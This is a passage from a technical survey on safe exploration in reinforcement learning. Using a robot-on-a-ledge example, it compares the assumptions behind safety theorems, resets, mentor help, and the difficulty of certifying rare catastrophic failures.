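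Vignola and colleagues replace the search for the worst model with sampling. Their algorithm draws many possible dynamics from a Gaussian process and picks a policy that meets a slightly tightened limit under all of them. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics, so a policy that is safe under every sample is also safe in reality. Their safety theorem needs no Lipschitz constants and requires costs only to be bounded, so a 0-or-1 fall label qualifies. But it also assumes that some policy stays below the limit by a known margin under every model that the prior knowledge allows.

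"Close" is again a strict condition. For the four-dimensional ledge robot with 500 steps, noise of 0.1 and a margin of 0.03, one sample has to match the true dynamics to within $6 \times 10^{-9}$ everywhere. If the prior standard deviation is 1, matching them at even a single point would take more than $10^{33}$ samples. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large but report that far fewer were enough in practice.

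These tiny tolerances have the same cause as the large last term in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' bound. An error at one step can change the cost of all later steps, and errors can occur at every step, so the bound grows with the square of the horizon. A dynamics model doesn't remove this factor, but the error that the factor multiplies shrinks with more data, whereas in the conservative critic's bound that error depends on the size of the policy update.

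The experiments support planning for uncertainty, although they don't use the theoretical constants. On simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, As and colleagues' algorithm incurred no costs during exploration, while a version that used only the average model violated its limits. Vignola and colleagues made the same comparison on the same kinds of task and also saw violations only with the average model. They then repeated it on a real race car with three random seeds, where their algorithm stayed within the limit and the version that used only the average critic had higher costs.

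With neural networks, someone has to supply the initial knowledge. In their camera-based tasks, As and colleagues gave every method a warm-up of 200,000 steps to calibrate its model and did not count safety violations during it. Their algorithm then exceeded its cost limits much less than the competing methods, with slightly lower reward than one of them. The warm-up made up less than 5 percent of the data, but nothing limited the number of failures in it. On a real robot, both the warm-up and the deliberate failures in Recovery RL's offline data would need supervision.

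### Known dynamics and unknown danger

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, study the reverse problem, in which the agent knows exactly where each action leads but not which places are safe. Their example is a Mars rover that has a map but doesn't know which terrain it can cross. At each place it visits, the rover gets a noisy measurement of a safety score, and it must never enter a place whose true score is below a threshold $h$.

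The proof assumes that the safety score has a known Lipschitz constant $L$, that the number of states is finite, and that the rover starts among states known to be safe. It doesn't need a complexity bound or Gaussian noise. If the score at one state is at least $l$, the score at a state a distance $x$ away is at least $l-Lx$. The rover may go there if this lower bound is at least $h$ and the rover can also get back. With probability at least 1−ω, it never enters an unsafe state. This guarantee is stronger than a limit on expected cost because it covers every step.

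The guarantee depends on $L$. If the value at a place exceeds the threshold by 0.2 and the designer has set $L$ to 10 per metre, the algorithm treats everything within 2 centimetres as safe. If the true constant is 20, only 1 centimetre is justified, and no measurement at the original place would reveal the mistake.

The algorithm estimates the score at a place by averaging measurements nearby. The computation for each update stays constant as data accumulate, whereas the computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points. But averaging leaves an error of up to $L$ times the averaging radius, which more data can't remove. On real Martian terrain data, the algorithm found almost three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time and without a violation.

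The method needs a graded score that indicates danger in advance. A label that records only whether a fall occurred doesn't do this. On a grid, such a label has a Lipschitz constant, but the constant is so large that knowing one cell is safe doesn't establish that its neighbour is safe.

### Assumptions in common

| Theorem | Randomness allowed | Known limit on the unknown function | Known to be safe at the start | What it limits |
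|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | None | Error range contains every true next state | Nothing, but some action must qualify | Unsafe actions |
| As and colleagues | Gaussian noise | Complexity, Lipschitz constants | A set of policies | Expected cost per episode |
| Wendl and colleagues | Gaussian noise | Complexity, Lipschitz constants | A backup policy | Expected discounted cost, but the proof has a gap |
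| Vignola and colleagues | Gaussian noise | Complexity | A policy with a margin | Expected cost per episode |
| Murali and colleagues | Noisy measurements only | Lipschitz constant of the safety score | A set of states | Every state visited |

All five theorems assume a limit on how the unknown function behaves between and beyond the data. Without one, a thousand safe steps along the wall would provide no evidence about the next spot. Thomas and colleagues assume calibration directly, while the others derive their error ranges from assumptions about smoothness or complexity. The other four also assume that the designer knows something safe at the start. Thomas and colleagues avoid this assumption by covering only states in which some action qualifies, but a robot with no data may not find a qualifying action.

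The strongest argument for this family is that its premises are explicit. An engineer can discuss whether a robot's noise is Gaussian, how quickly its motion changes with position, and whether the backup policy works under the worst plausible model. By contrast, nobody can calculate the decisive quantity in the conservative critic's bound in advance.

The error range also narrows as data arrive. When random noise is the main source of uncertainty, four times as many observations near a point halve the uncertainty there. The robot can then do more without any change to the cost limit. Where data are scarce, the error range is wide and the robot behaves more cautiously, because either the backup policy acts or the algorithm rejects the plan.

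This only works if the smoothness assumption is true, because that assumption justifies extending confidence from places the robot has visited to places it hasn't. If a narrow patch of ice lies between two well-explored stretches of the ledge, the model will assign low uncertainty to the ice as well. Each further step on either side lowers that uncertainty, and the model can't correct its prediction for the ice until the robot steps on it.

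## Resets and irreversible failure

If the robot steps on the ice and falls, the next episode begins with the robot back at the start of the ledge, undamaged. Most of the theorems rely on this *reset*. It is so common in reinforcement learning that papers rarely list it among their assumptions.

The proofs use resets in several ways. Failure is *absorbing*, which means an agent that fails stays failed for the rest of the episode and adds no further cost. A fall therefore adds at most 1 to the total cost of an episode, however much damage it does. The next episode begins from a fresh start state, so the backup policy of Wagener and colleagues has to be safe only from there. This is a modest requirement because the robot keeps returning to that start. Without resets, each crossing would begin where the last one ended, and the backup policy would have to be safe from all those places. Bharadhwaj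 and colleagues also measure the failure rate as an average over a round of episodes, so a robot that has fallen must be able to start the next one.

As a result, a catastrophe ends only one episode. Suppose a fall in the tenth of 10,000 crossings destroys the robot. It loses the remaining 9,990 crossings, but the failure count rises by one, as it would after a harmless stumble. Bharadhwaj and colleagues begin their paper with a four-legged robot that crashes and is too damaged to try again, but in their formal setting that robot starts the next episode unharmed.

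### When there is only one robot

Without resets, the roughly 5 percent chance of completing 100 crossings at χ = 0.03 becomes the robot's chance of surviving them. A bound on total failures says little about such a robot, because the total can never exceed one. The useful quantity is the probability of no failure at all:

$$\Pr(\text{no failure in } N \text{ episodes})=\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-\chi_t)\approx\exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{N}\chi_t\Big),$$

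where $\chi_t$ is the failure probability in episode $t$.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' shrinking limit permits about 6 failures in 10,000 episodes, which a laboratory with spare robots might accept. A single robot at the limit would have about a 0.3 percent chance of surviving those episodes. That chance approaches zero as training continues, because the sum of the permitted risks grows without bound. If the limit fell in proportion to $1/t^2$ instead of $1/\sqrt t$, the risks would add up to about 0.05, and the robot would have a 95 percent chance of surviving however long it trained.

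But the algorithm couldn't enforce that limit by counting failures. A robot that is still running has never failed, so its measured failure rate is always zero. With χ fixed at 0.03, the veto threshold stays at its most permissive value, 0.0003, whether the true risk per crossing is 3 percent or 0.003 percent.

Another option is to treat the whole training run as one long episode. A run of 10,000 crossings, each 500 steps long, lasts 5 million steps, while the effective horizon at γ = 0.99 is only 100. Extending the horizon to 5 million steps also increases the multiplier on critic error in Wagener and colleagues' bound. For the bound to rise by no more than one percentage point, the sum of critic slack and intervention tolerance would have to stay below 0.000000002.

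### Lasting damage and stranding

Some damage carries over from one episode to the next without ending learning. Suppose each fall bends the robot's leg and raises the probability of falling in later crossings by half. If that probability starts at 3 percent, the robot first falls after 33 crossings on average, then after another 22, then after another 15. After nine falls, which take about 100 crossings on average, it falls on every crossing. With an undamaged leg, it would have fallen about three times in those 100 crossings.

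The theorems can't represent leg damage that lasts from one episode to the next, because they assume that the start states and the effects of actions stay the same across episodes. A designer could include the leg's condition in the state, but then each fall would change the state in which the next episode starts, and the proofs require start states that don't change.

An agent can also permanently lose options without failing. Suppose the robot steps down onto a lower ledge and can't climb back, but remains undamaged. It never receives a failure label, so an exact critic assigns the step zero risk. The lower ledge isn't an irrecoverable state in the usual sense either, because no failure follows. The critic theorems cover this case only if the designer has marked the lower ledge as unsafe.

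### An emergency stop that always works

Some methods need more than a reset between episodes. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues' method needs one after every step. If a person took ten seconds for each reset, the resets for a single 500-step crossing would take 83 minutes.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* proposes an algorithm called MASE, which is meant to keep the cost of every action below a limit with high probability. MASE estimates an action's cost, adds the uncertainty of the estimate, and permits the action only if the sum is within the limit. If no action qualifies, the agent uses an emergency stop $\hat a$, which the paper assumes to satisfy

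$$P(s_1\mid s,\hat a)=1\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where $s_1$ is the start state. The stop therefore works from anywhere and never fails.

MASE penalises the action that led to the stop, to discourage the agent from relying on stops. The penalty is a constant divided by the smallest uncertainty among the available actions. With a constant of 1, an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2, and 0.01 gives a penalty of 100. Early in training, when estimates are poor, many stops are unnecessary and the penalties are small. Later stops bring larger penalties and are more likely to have prevented a real violation. MASE had no violations during training in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots.

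With such a stop, no state is irrecoverable. Even a car that can no longer brake in time for a pedestrian goes back to the start of the road. Wendl and colleagues object that the stop can effectively "stop time" in any state. The assumption is reasonable for a slow robot arm with a person standing by. The MASE paper acknowledges that human intervention may be too expensive in hazardous places, and suggests that an agent there should learn to return to the start by itself.

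### Keeping a way home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. An environment is *ergodic* if an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. In such an environment every mistake is recoverable, so an algorithm can explore by going to the states it has visited least. Most exploration guarantees assume ergodicity, but this assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which may not be able to fly again after a crash.

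In their definition, someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$. The exploration policy π is safe if a return policy can then bring the agent home with high enough probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{belief}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\Pr(\text{the return policy gets home from } s_T)\big]\ge 1-\chi.$$

The outer average runs over all the dynamics the agent considers possible, weighted by its belief in each. This definition covers agents that are stranded as well as those that are destroyed, because neither a rover stuck at the bottom of a crater nor a wrecked helicopter can get home. It also requires no failure labels.

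The same return policy has to work under all the possible dynamics. Suppose two paths lead up from the lower ledge, and one of them would destroy the robot, but the robot doesn't know which. A safe path back certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Planning with average dynamics doesn't work either. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. Averaged over the two cases, each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, so a robot that plans with the average predicts that it will get through after a few tries, when there is actually a 50 percent chance that it never will.

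Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem quickly. Their second theorem gives a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It uses the average dynamics but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain step. If the gate is open with probability $q$, the penalty is $2q(1-q)$ per attempt, and the estimated probability of getting home is $2q-1$. For $q = 0.8$, that estimate is 0.6, which doubles the estimated risk of being stuck from 0.2 to 0.4. They found the same factor of two in one of their examples.

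In a test of the method, a simulated rover explored 2 square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave.

| Permitted probability of no return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7,680 |
| 10% | 12,660 |
| 30% | 35,975 |
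| No limit | 3,214 |

The rover without a limit soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. So the safety constraint improved exploration here, although a limit of zero would have made safe exploration impossible.

This method needs a prior belief about the dynamics instead of resets, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that belief. The algorithm makes a new plan after every step, using the current state as the new home state. The permitted 2 percent risk applies to each plan separately, so the theorem doesn't limit the total risk over all 15,000 steps.

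*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires both safe ground and a safe way back, because being able to return doesn't make the journey safe. On a smaller area of Mars, its method explored more than 80 percent of the ground that the rover could safely reach. A version that ignored the way back quickly reached a place with no safe path onwards. Another version, which considered only whether the rover could get back, ruled nothing out because its model treated every place as reachable.

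### Learning to undo

An agent can also learn to reset itself by practice. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies that take turns. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy then tries to return the robot to a start state. The reset policy's critic is also used to veto actions. If a successful return earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the critic estimates the probability of returning. When this estimate is too low for a proposed action, the reset policy takes over before the robot executes the action.

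Nobody can tell directly whether a state is irreversible, so the algorithm treats it as irreversible after a set number of failed reset attempts. It then triggers a *hard reset*, usually performed by a person. Allowing more attempts reduces the number of hard resets, but a robot that really is stuck spends longer learning nothing.

In a small grid world, a stricter veto cut hard resets by 78 percent without making the task take longer to solve. When a simulated arm had to push a puck without knocking it out of reach, the method needed half as many hard resets as ordinary training to earn the same reward. For a simulated cheetah running near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and earned more reward. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted this critic for one of their baselines, and their own conservative critic had fewer failures than that baseline.

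Eysenbach and colleagues' method reduces hard resets but doesn't eliminate them, and they don't prove a safety bound. The critic learns which states are irreversible from failed attempts to leave them, so someone has to rescue the robot after each failed attempt. If the first irreversible state destroys the robot, the critic learns nothing from it. The method can also miss lasting damage. In the running tasks, the reset reward is high when the robot stands upright, so a robot standing on a cracked leg would count as fully reset.

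### Agents that try everything

An agent that must find the best behaviour risks irreversible failure if it has no resets or known way back to a safe state. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. In every environment that a computer could simulate, the expected future reward of such an agent approaches the best possible from its current situation.

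Their main theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn almost maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, including the agent's own destruction, the agent will with probability 1 either cause it or eventually stop having recurring chances to cause it.

The proof shows that the agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose the ledge robot has jumped off a low step ten times and gained nothing. In some conceivable environment, the eleventh jump leads to maximal reward forever. Until that jump, this environment is indistinguishable from the real one, so an agent that must eventually do well in both has to jump again. The same argument applies after each further jump. If a course of action destroys the agent with probability at least $q$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-q)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

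By the theorem, if the agent is not destroyed, destruction becomes inaccessible to it, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. Even a railing that a robot can't climb could count as incapacitation. But they argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, being unable to destroy itself would mean a huge loss of capacity.

The result doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out some environments in advance. An engineer who knows that jumping is never worthwhile can forbid it. The result also doesn't apply to an agent that accepts less than the best reward, as SAILR's learner does when a veto blocks an action that would bring more reward. An agent can also stop exploring because, given its beliefs, exploring is no longer worthwhile. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and an action that may start to give a reward of 1 at an unknown time. The uncertain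 action is worth trying at the start. But if it fails at step 100, the agent becomes about 99 percent sure that it will never give that reward, and another try isn't worth giving up the sure reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more often it hands over control. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over approaches zero, and that Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proof assumes that Mentee's prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy. In a small grid world with permanent traps, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, while handing over control in about 7 percent of steps.

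The paper notes that Mentee isn't guaranteed to be safe overall, because it can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own beliefs. The theorem about reward doesn't rule this out, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over in Mentee's current situation, and if Mentee is already in a trap, the mentor would do no better.

### Asking a mentor before it is too late

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead compare whole runs of an agent with those of a mentor it can ask for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of surviving the run. *Regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent sees the mentor's action when it asks, but never observes the probabilities. The aim is for regret to approach zero as runs get longer,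 while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

The first theorem shows that worst-case regret approaches 1 for any agent that asks the mentor for help at a vanishing share of steps. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly fails to survive, even though the mentor is certain to.

Mistakes that are each almost harmless can together make failure almost certain. Suppose the ledge has 10,000 sections, each with one safe action and one that is fatal with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The robot can't infer the safe action in one section from the others. If it takes a million steps at random places and asks for help 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 90 percent of the sections. It guesses wrong half the time, so its chance of survival is at most about 1 in 77,000.

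The positive theorem makes two further assumptions. The first, *local generalisation*, is that copying what the mentor would do in a state a distance $x$ away adds at most $Lx$ to the risk. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm predicts the mentor's action and queries the mentor when the nearest state in which the mentor took that action is too far away. It also occasionally queries the mentor at random to improve its predictions.

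Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They first give a general version of the safety bound, in which the total added risk is at most $L$ times the distance at which the agent asks for help, times the number of wrong predictions. In a run of $T$ steps with $n$ state dimensions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, these quantities are

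$$\text{distance}=T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}},\qquad \text{wrong predictions}\approx T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}},\qquad \text{questions}\approx T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Longer runs contain more mistakes, but each mistake adds less risk. For a robot with four state dimensions and 10 billion steps, the distance is 0.01 and the number of mistakes is about 10, so the total added risk is about 0.1$L$. At 60 decisions per second, the run would last about five years, and the mentor would have to answer a billion questions. The logarithm omitted here multiplies the risk by about 20, which raises the bound to about 2$L$ and makes it uninformative at $L$ = 1. Reducing the questions from 10 percent of steps to 1 percent would take about $10^{20}$ steps.

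The guarantee on reward covers environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states, with no resets and no prior knowledge of the environment. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the fraction of steps on which it asks the mentor for help approaches zero. The theorem measures regret by comparing an agent and a mentor that start in the same state but may then reach different ones, so if the agent falls into a trap at step 10, all the reward the mentor earns afterwards counts in the comparison. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier result as strong. Previous guarantees of this kind assumed finitely many states, and their regret bounds grew in proportion to the number of states.

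Plaut and colleagues argue that some such help is unavoidable. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, no algorithm can tell which is which without further information. Theorists have dealt with this by assuming that every error is recoverable (as with resets), by giving the agent prior knowledge (such as a backup policy known to be safe), or by letting it ask for help.

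A mentor also has to answer before the robot acts, which is easier for a surgeon supervising a slow procedure than for a driver supervising 60 decisions per second. Local generalisation fails at a narrow patch of ice if the robot's description of its situation makes the ice look like the dry ledge beside it. If the description distinguishes the two, local generalisation can hold, and the robot only has to recognise that the ice is unfamiliar.

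Finally, regret is measured against the mentor. If the mentor falls in 4.9 percent of crossings, its chance of surviving 100 crossings is less than 1 percent, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

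## Rare catastrophic failure

Suppose the ledge runs above a footpath, where a falling robot could kill someone. A designer might accept one fall in a million crossings, but not three in a hundred. Lowering χ from 0.03 to 0.000001 makes the theorems' premises much harder to meet, though the algebra stays the same. In Wagener and colleagues' bound, for example, the critic's error must stay below about 0.000000005 to add no more than one fall per million crossings.

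### Severity

A limit on failure probability doesn't account for how bad the failure is. A robot that drops a block in 3 percent of episodes and a robot that kills someone in 3 percent of episodes both satisfy χ = 0.03. If one failure signal covers both events, a robot can satisfy the limit even if all its failures are deaths.

The designer could give the two events different costs, say 1 for a dropped block and 1,000,000 for a death. A limit of 0.03 on expected cost then permits at most three deaths in 100 million episodes. But the critic must then predict values between 0 and a million. An error of 0.00005 of the range used to add one percentage point to Wagener and colleagues' bound. The same relative error is now 50 units of cost and adds almost 10,000 to the bound. Separate limits for blocks and deaths avoid this problem, but the limit for deaths still has to be extremely low.

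### The floor set by the confidence shortfall

Many of the theorems hold only with probability 1−ω. If the bound is void, the theorem doesn't rule out certain failure, so the most it can show about the overall risk of an episode is

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le(1-\omega)\,\chi+\omega.$$

With ω = 0.05 and χ = 0.000001, the right-hand side is 0.050001. The designer therefore can't use a guarantee that holds with probability 0.95 to show that the overall risk is below 5 percent, however small χ is. The true risk may be far lower, but the designer would need another argument to show it.

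A designer can easily make ω very small. But ω does not include the chance that a premise is false or that the proof contains a mistake, which is much harder to reduce.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when a scientific report estimates a very low probability of catastrophe, almost all of the risk can come from the possibility that the report is wrong. Suppose a report puts the probability at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million.

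A flaw rate of one in a thousand papers is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The gap in Wendl and colleagues' safety proof is a flaw of this sort, and no choice of ω accounts for it.

A second, independent argument helps because, if each argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000. But a critic and a backup policy trained on the same failure labels don't provide independent arguments, because one missing label can cause errors in both.

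### No failures to learn from

At one failure per million episodes, a training run of 10,000 episodes has about a 1 percent chance of containing any failure. In the other 99 percent of runs, every failure label is zero. A critic that fits these data perfectly predicts zero risk for every action, so a veto with a positive threshold blocks nothing. The training loss is also zero, so it does not reveal the problem.

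A run of this length can only produce a recorded failure rate of zero or of at least one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the true rate.

### What a clean record proves

An engineer can still draw a conclusion from a record without failures. If the true failure probability is $p$, then $n$ independent episodes all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n,$$

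which is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests of language models. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would still pass a benchmark of 313 prompts without a single harmful answer 73 percent of the time.

Certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million clean episodes. At 60 decisions per second, a 500-step crossing lasts about 8 seconds, so the ledge robot would have to walk for 290 days without a fall. A single fall would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million episodes. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives three billion clean runs for a rate of one in a billion, which would take the robot about 790 years.

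To be likely to pass, the robot also has to fail much less often than the rate it is meant to demonstrate. If its true failure rate is one in a million episodes, it has only a 5 percent chance of completing three million without a failure. For a 90 percent chance, its true failure rate must be about one in 28 million.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact version of this calculation to test finished policies whose inner workings the buyer can't inspect. About 45 episodes without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 5 percent with 90 percent confidence. The method requires independent episodes, each from a fresh reset, and a policy that doesn't change during the test. During training, the designer would have to run three million episodes with each new policy to learn whether it was safe to run.

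### SQRL's minimum failure probability

Srinivasan and colleagues assume that an action's probability of failure is either zero or more than ε, which excludes rare failures. At ε = 0.05, their theorem doesn't apply to a ledge where the probability of failure is $p$ = 0.001.

The filter doesn't help here either. With SQRL's default discount factor of 0.7, an exact critic assigns a risk of about 0.0023 to a robot that always stays on the edge. This is well below the 0.05 threshold, so the filter allows every edge step, and the robot falls in 39 percent of its crossings.

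The designer could lower ε until the assumption holds. The proof requires a failure probability of at least ε/γ, so ε would have to be at most 0.0007 for $p$ = 0.001 and 0.0000007 for one failure in a million steps. To choose this value, the designer must already know the smallest failure probability of any action. The critic must also be accurate at that scale, which is impossible if its training data don't include the failure.

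On a real robot, there may be no smallest positive probability of failure. If random noise pushes the robot sideways, its probability of falling usually rises gradually as it gets closer to the edge. For any positive ε the designer picks, there is some distance from the edge at which that probability is above zero but below ε.

### Almost-sure safety after limited exposure

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that aims to find every action that could cause damage, however unlikely the damage is. The algorithm initially treats all actions as safe. When an action causes damage, the algorithm rules it out permanently. It also rules out any action that can lead to a state where no safe action remains.

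They define *exposure* as the number of times the agent takes an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. If $T$ is the step at which the algorithm has found every unsafe state-action pair, their theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{exposure}]\le\mathbb{E}[T]\le(L+1)\,\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\rho}\,\log\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|+1\big).$$

Here ρ is a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability, and $L$ is the longest delay before damage from an unsafe action can appear. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, a correct 0-or-1 damage signal, and the ability to try any action in any state at will. Unlike SQRL's threshold, ρ can be as small as necessary, but the theorem's bound grows in proportion to 1/ρ.

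For a ledge with 100 positions, two actions, $L$ = 1 and ρ = 0.001, the bound is about 2.1 million samples. If a fall has a probability of one in a million, the bound rises to about 2.1 billion. The robot has to fall to learn that an edge step is unsafe, so if the edge is dangerous at all 100 positions, it falls 100 times, once at each position. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot avoid unsafe events during training, so a finite limit on exposure would not prevent a death if the first fall were fatal.

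The designer also can't observe when the algorithm has found the last unsafe action. The high-probability version of the paper's bound gives a waiting time that depends on ρ and $L$, and for 95 percent confidence it is four times the bound above. Stopping at a fixed time therefore again leaves some chance that an unsafe action hasn't been found, even though the algorithm eventually finds every unsafe action with probability 1.

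In their simulation, a robot had to cross a room without hitting the walls or an obstacle. The algorithm first spent two million episodes finding unsafe actions. A learner that avoided these actions then reached its goal in all 100 test runs at every stage of training shown. An ordinary learner reached the goal in only about half of its test runs after 50,000 episodes.

### Limits on the worst episodes

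Other methods limit how bad the worst episodes can be. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows why limiting the average instead can be a poor substitute. In its small example, a certain action causes one unit of damage each time it is used. When expected damage is limited to 5 units, the best policy keeps choosing this action with probability 5/6, so damage exceeds 5 units in about a third of episodes.

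A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is a compromise between a limit on the average cost and an almost-sure limit. At the 10 percent level, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes. If 90 episodes out of 100 have a cost of 0 and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each, the mean is 10 but the CVaR is 100.

This distinction disappears when the cost is a 0-or-1 failure label. If the failure probability $p$ is at most 10 percent, the CVaR over the worst 10 percent of outcomes is $p/0.1$, so limiting it to 0.03 is the same as limiting the failure probability to 0.003. CVaR therefore helps only when costs differ in size, and someone still has to decide how much worse a death is than a dropped block.

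Even moderately rare bad episodes are hard to control. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. In one task, Achiam and colleagues' algorithm met the limit with a mean cost of 19, but its worst episodes averaged 139. It also earned only about a ninth of the best methods' reward.

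On navigation, stricter constraints, including several based on CVaR, reduced rewards to almost nothing before the worst episodes came within the limit. On four locomotion tasks, where the cost counts steps above a speed limit, several methods kept the worst episodes within the limit and earned high rewards. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Their CVaR figures each come from the worst ten of 100 test episodes, so they contain almost no information about one-in-a-million failures.

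### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses provide some information about failures that haven't happened yet. Suppose the ledge robot comes within 10 centimetres of the drop in 5 percent of its crossings. The engineer can record how close it gets in those crossings and use the distances to estimate how often it would reach the drop.

Extreme value theory provides a formula for this. For many distributions, the amount by which a quantity $X$ exceeds a high threshold $u$ approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

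$$\Pr(X>x)\approx\Pr(X>u)\left(1+\frac{\xi\,(x-u)}{b}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $b$ describes the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large excesses become rare. At ξ = 0, the bracket with its exponent becomes $e^{-(x-u)/b}$.

The estimate depends heavily on ξ. If the robot goes 1 centimetre past the line on average, the estimated fall probability is about 2.3 in a million crossings with ξ = 0 and about 28 in a million with ξ = 0.1. After 10,000 crossings, the engineer has about 500 near misses, and the standard error of ξ is about 0.045. The engineer could barely distinguish the two values from these data, although the estimated risks differ by a factor of twelve.

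*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses the formula to train a neural network to limit the worst 0.1 percent of losses. The paper proves that its risk estimate converges to the true value if losses above the threshold follow the Pareto form exactly, ξ is below 1/2, and the number of these losses keeps growing. It also notes that passing a statistical test for the Pareto form doesn't prove that the form is exact.

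Their main experiment was a financial simulation in which the network traded a share to offset losses on an option. In the most extreme 0.1 percent of market scenarios, its average loss was 10.03, compared with 17.49 for a network trained on the ordinary CVaR estimate. In ordinary scenarios, the two networks performed about equally well. The sudden price jumps that caused the extreme losses were rare but present in the training data. At the simulated jump rate, about 1,200 of the 50,000 paths in the smallest training set would contain one.

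*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theory to robot control and reports fewer violations during training. The method reuses samples from older policies because extreme samples are scarce and collecting them often requires risky exploration. It multiplies each old cost by how many times as likely the new policy is to take the same action. This preserves the average cost but can distort the tail. If an action has a cost of 10, and the old policy takes it in 10 percent of cases and the new policy in 30 percent, the method records a cost of 30 in 10 percent of cases. This gives the correct average of 3, but no episode had a cost of 30.

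*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* trains a model to predict how many steps away an unsafe state is and gives this prediction directly to the policy as an extra input. But the model needs examples of unsafe states. Every method based on near misses also assumes that catastrophes resemble them. If the robot's usual wobble causes the near misses but a rockfall causes the catastrophe, measuring the wobble more precisely won't reveal the risk of a rockfall.

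### Making rare failures common in a test

A simulator can produce rare failures on purpose. *Importance sampling* draws disturbances from a distribution that makes failure likely, then corrects for having done so:

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure}\}\times\frac{\Pr_{\text{real}}(\text{disturbance})}{\Pr_{\text{test}}(\text{disturbance})}\right].$$

Suppose the robot falls when a Gaussian gust is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about one in a million. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 10 percent of its value takes about 100 million ordinary draws. If the engineer centres the test distribution on the gust strength at which the robot falls, about 540 draws are enough.

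The method requires the real distribution of gusts. If the standard deviation of real gusts is 10 percent larger than in the simulator, the true fall probability is nearly eight times the estimate. Taking more samples wouldn't reveal this error.

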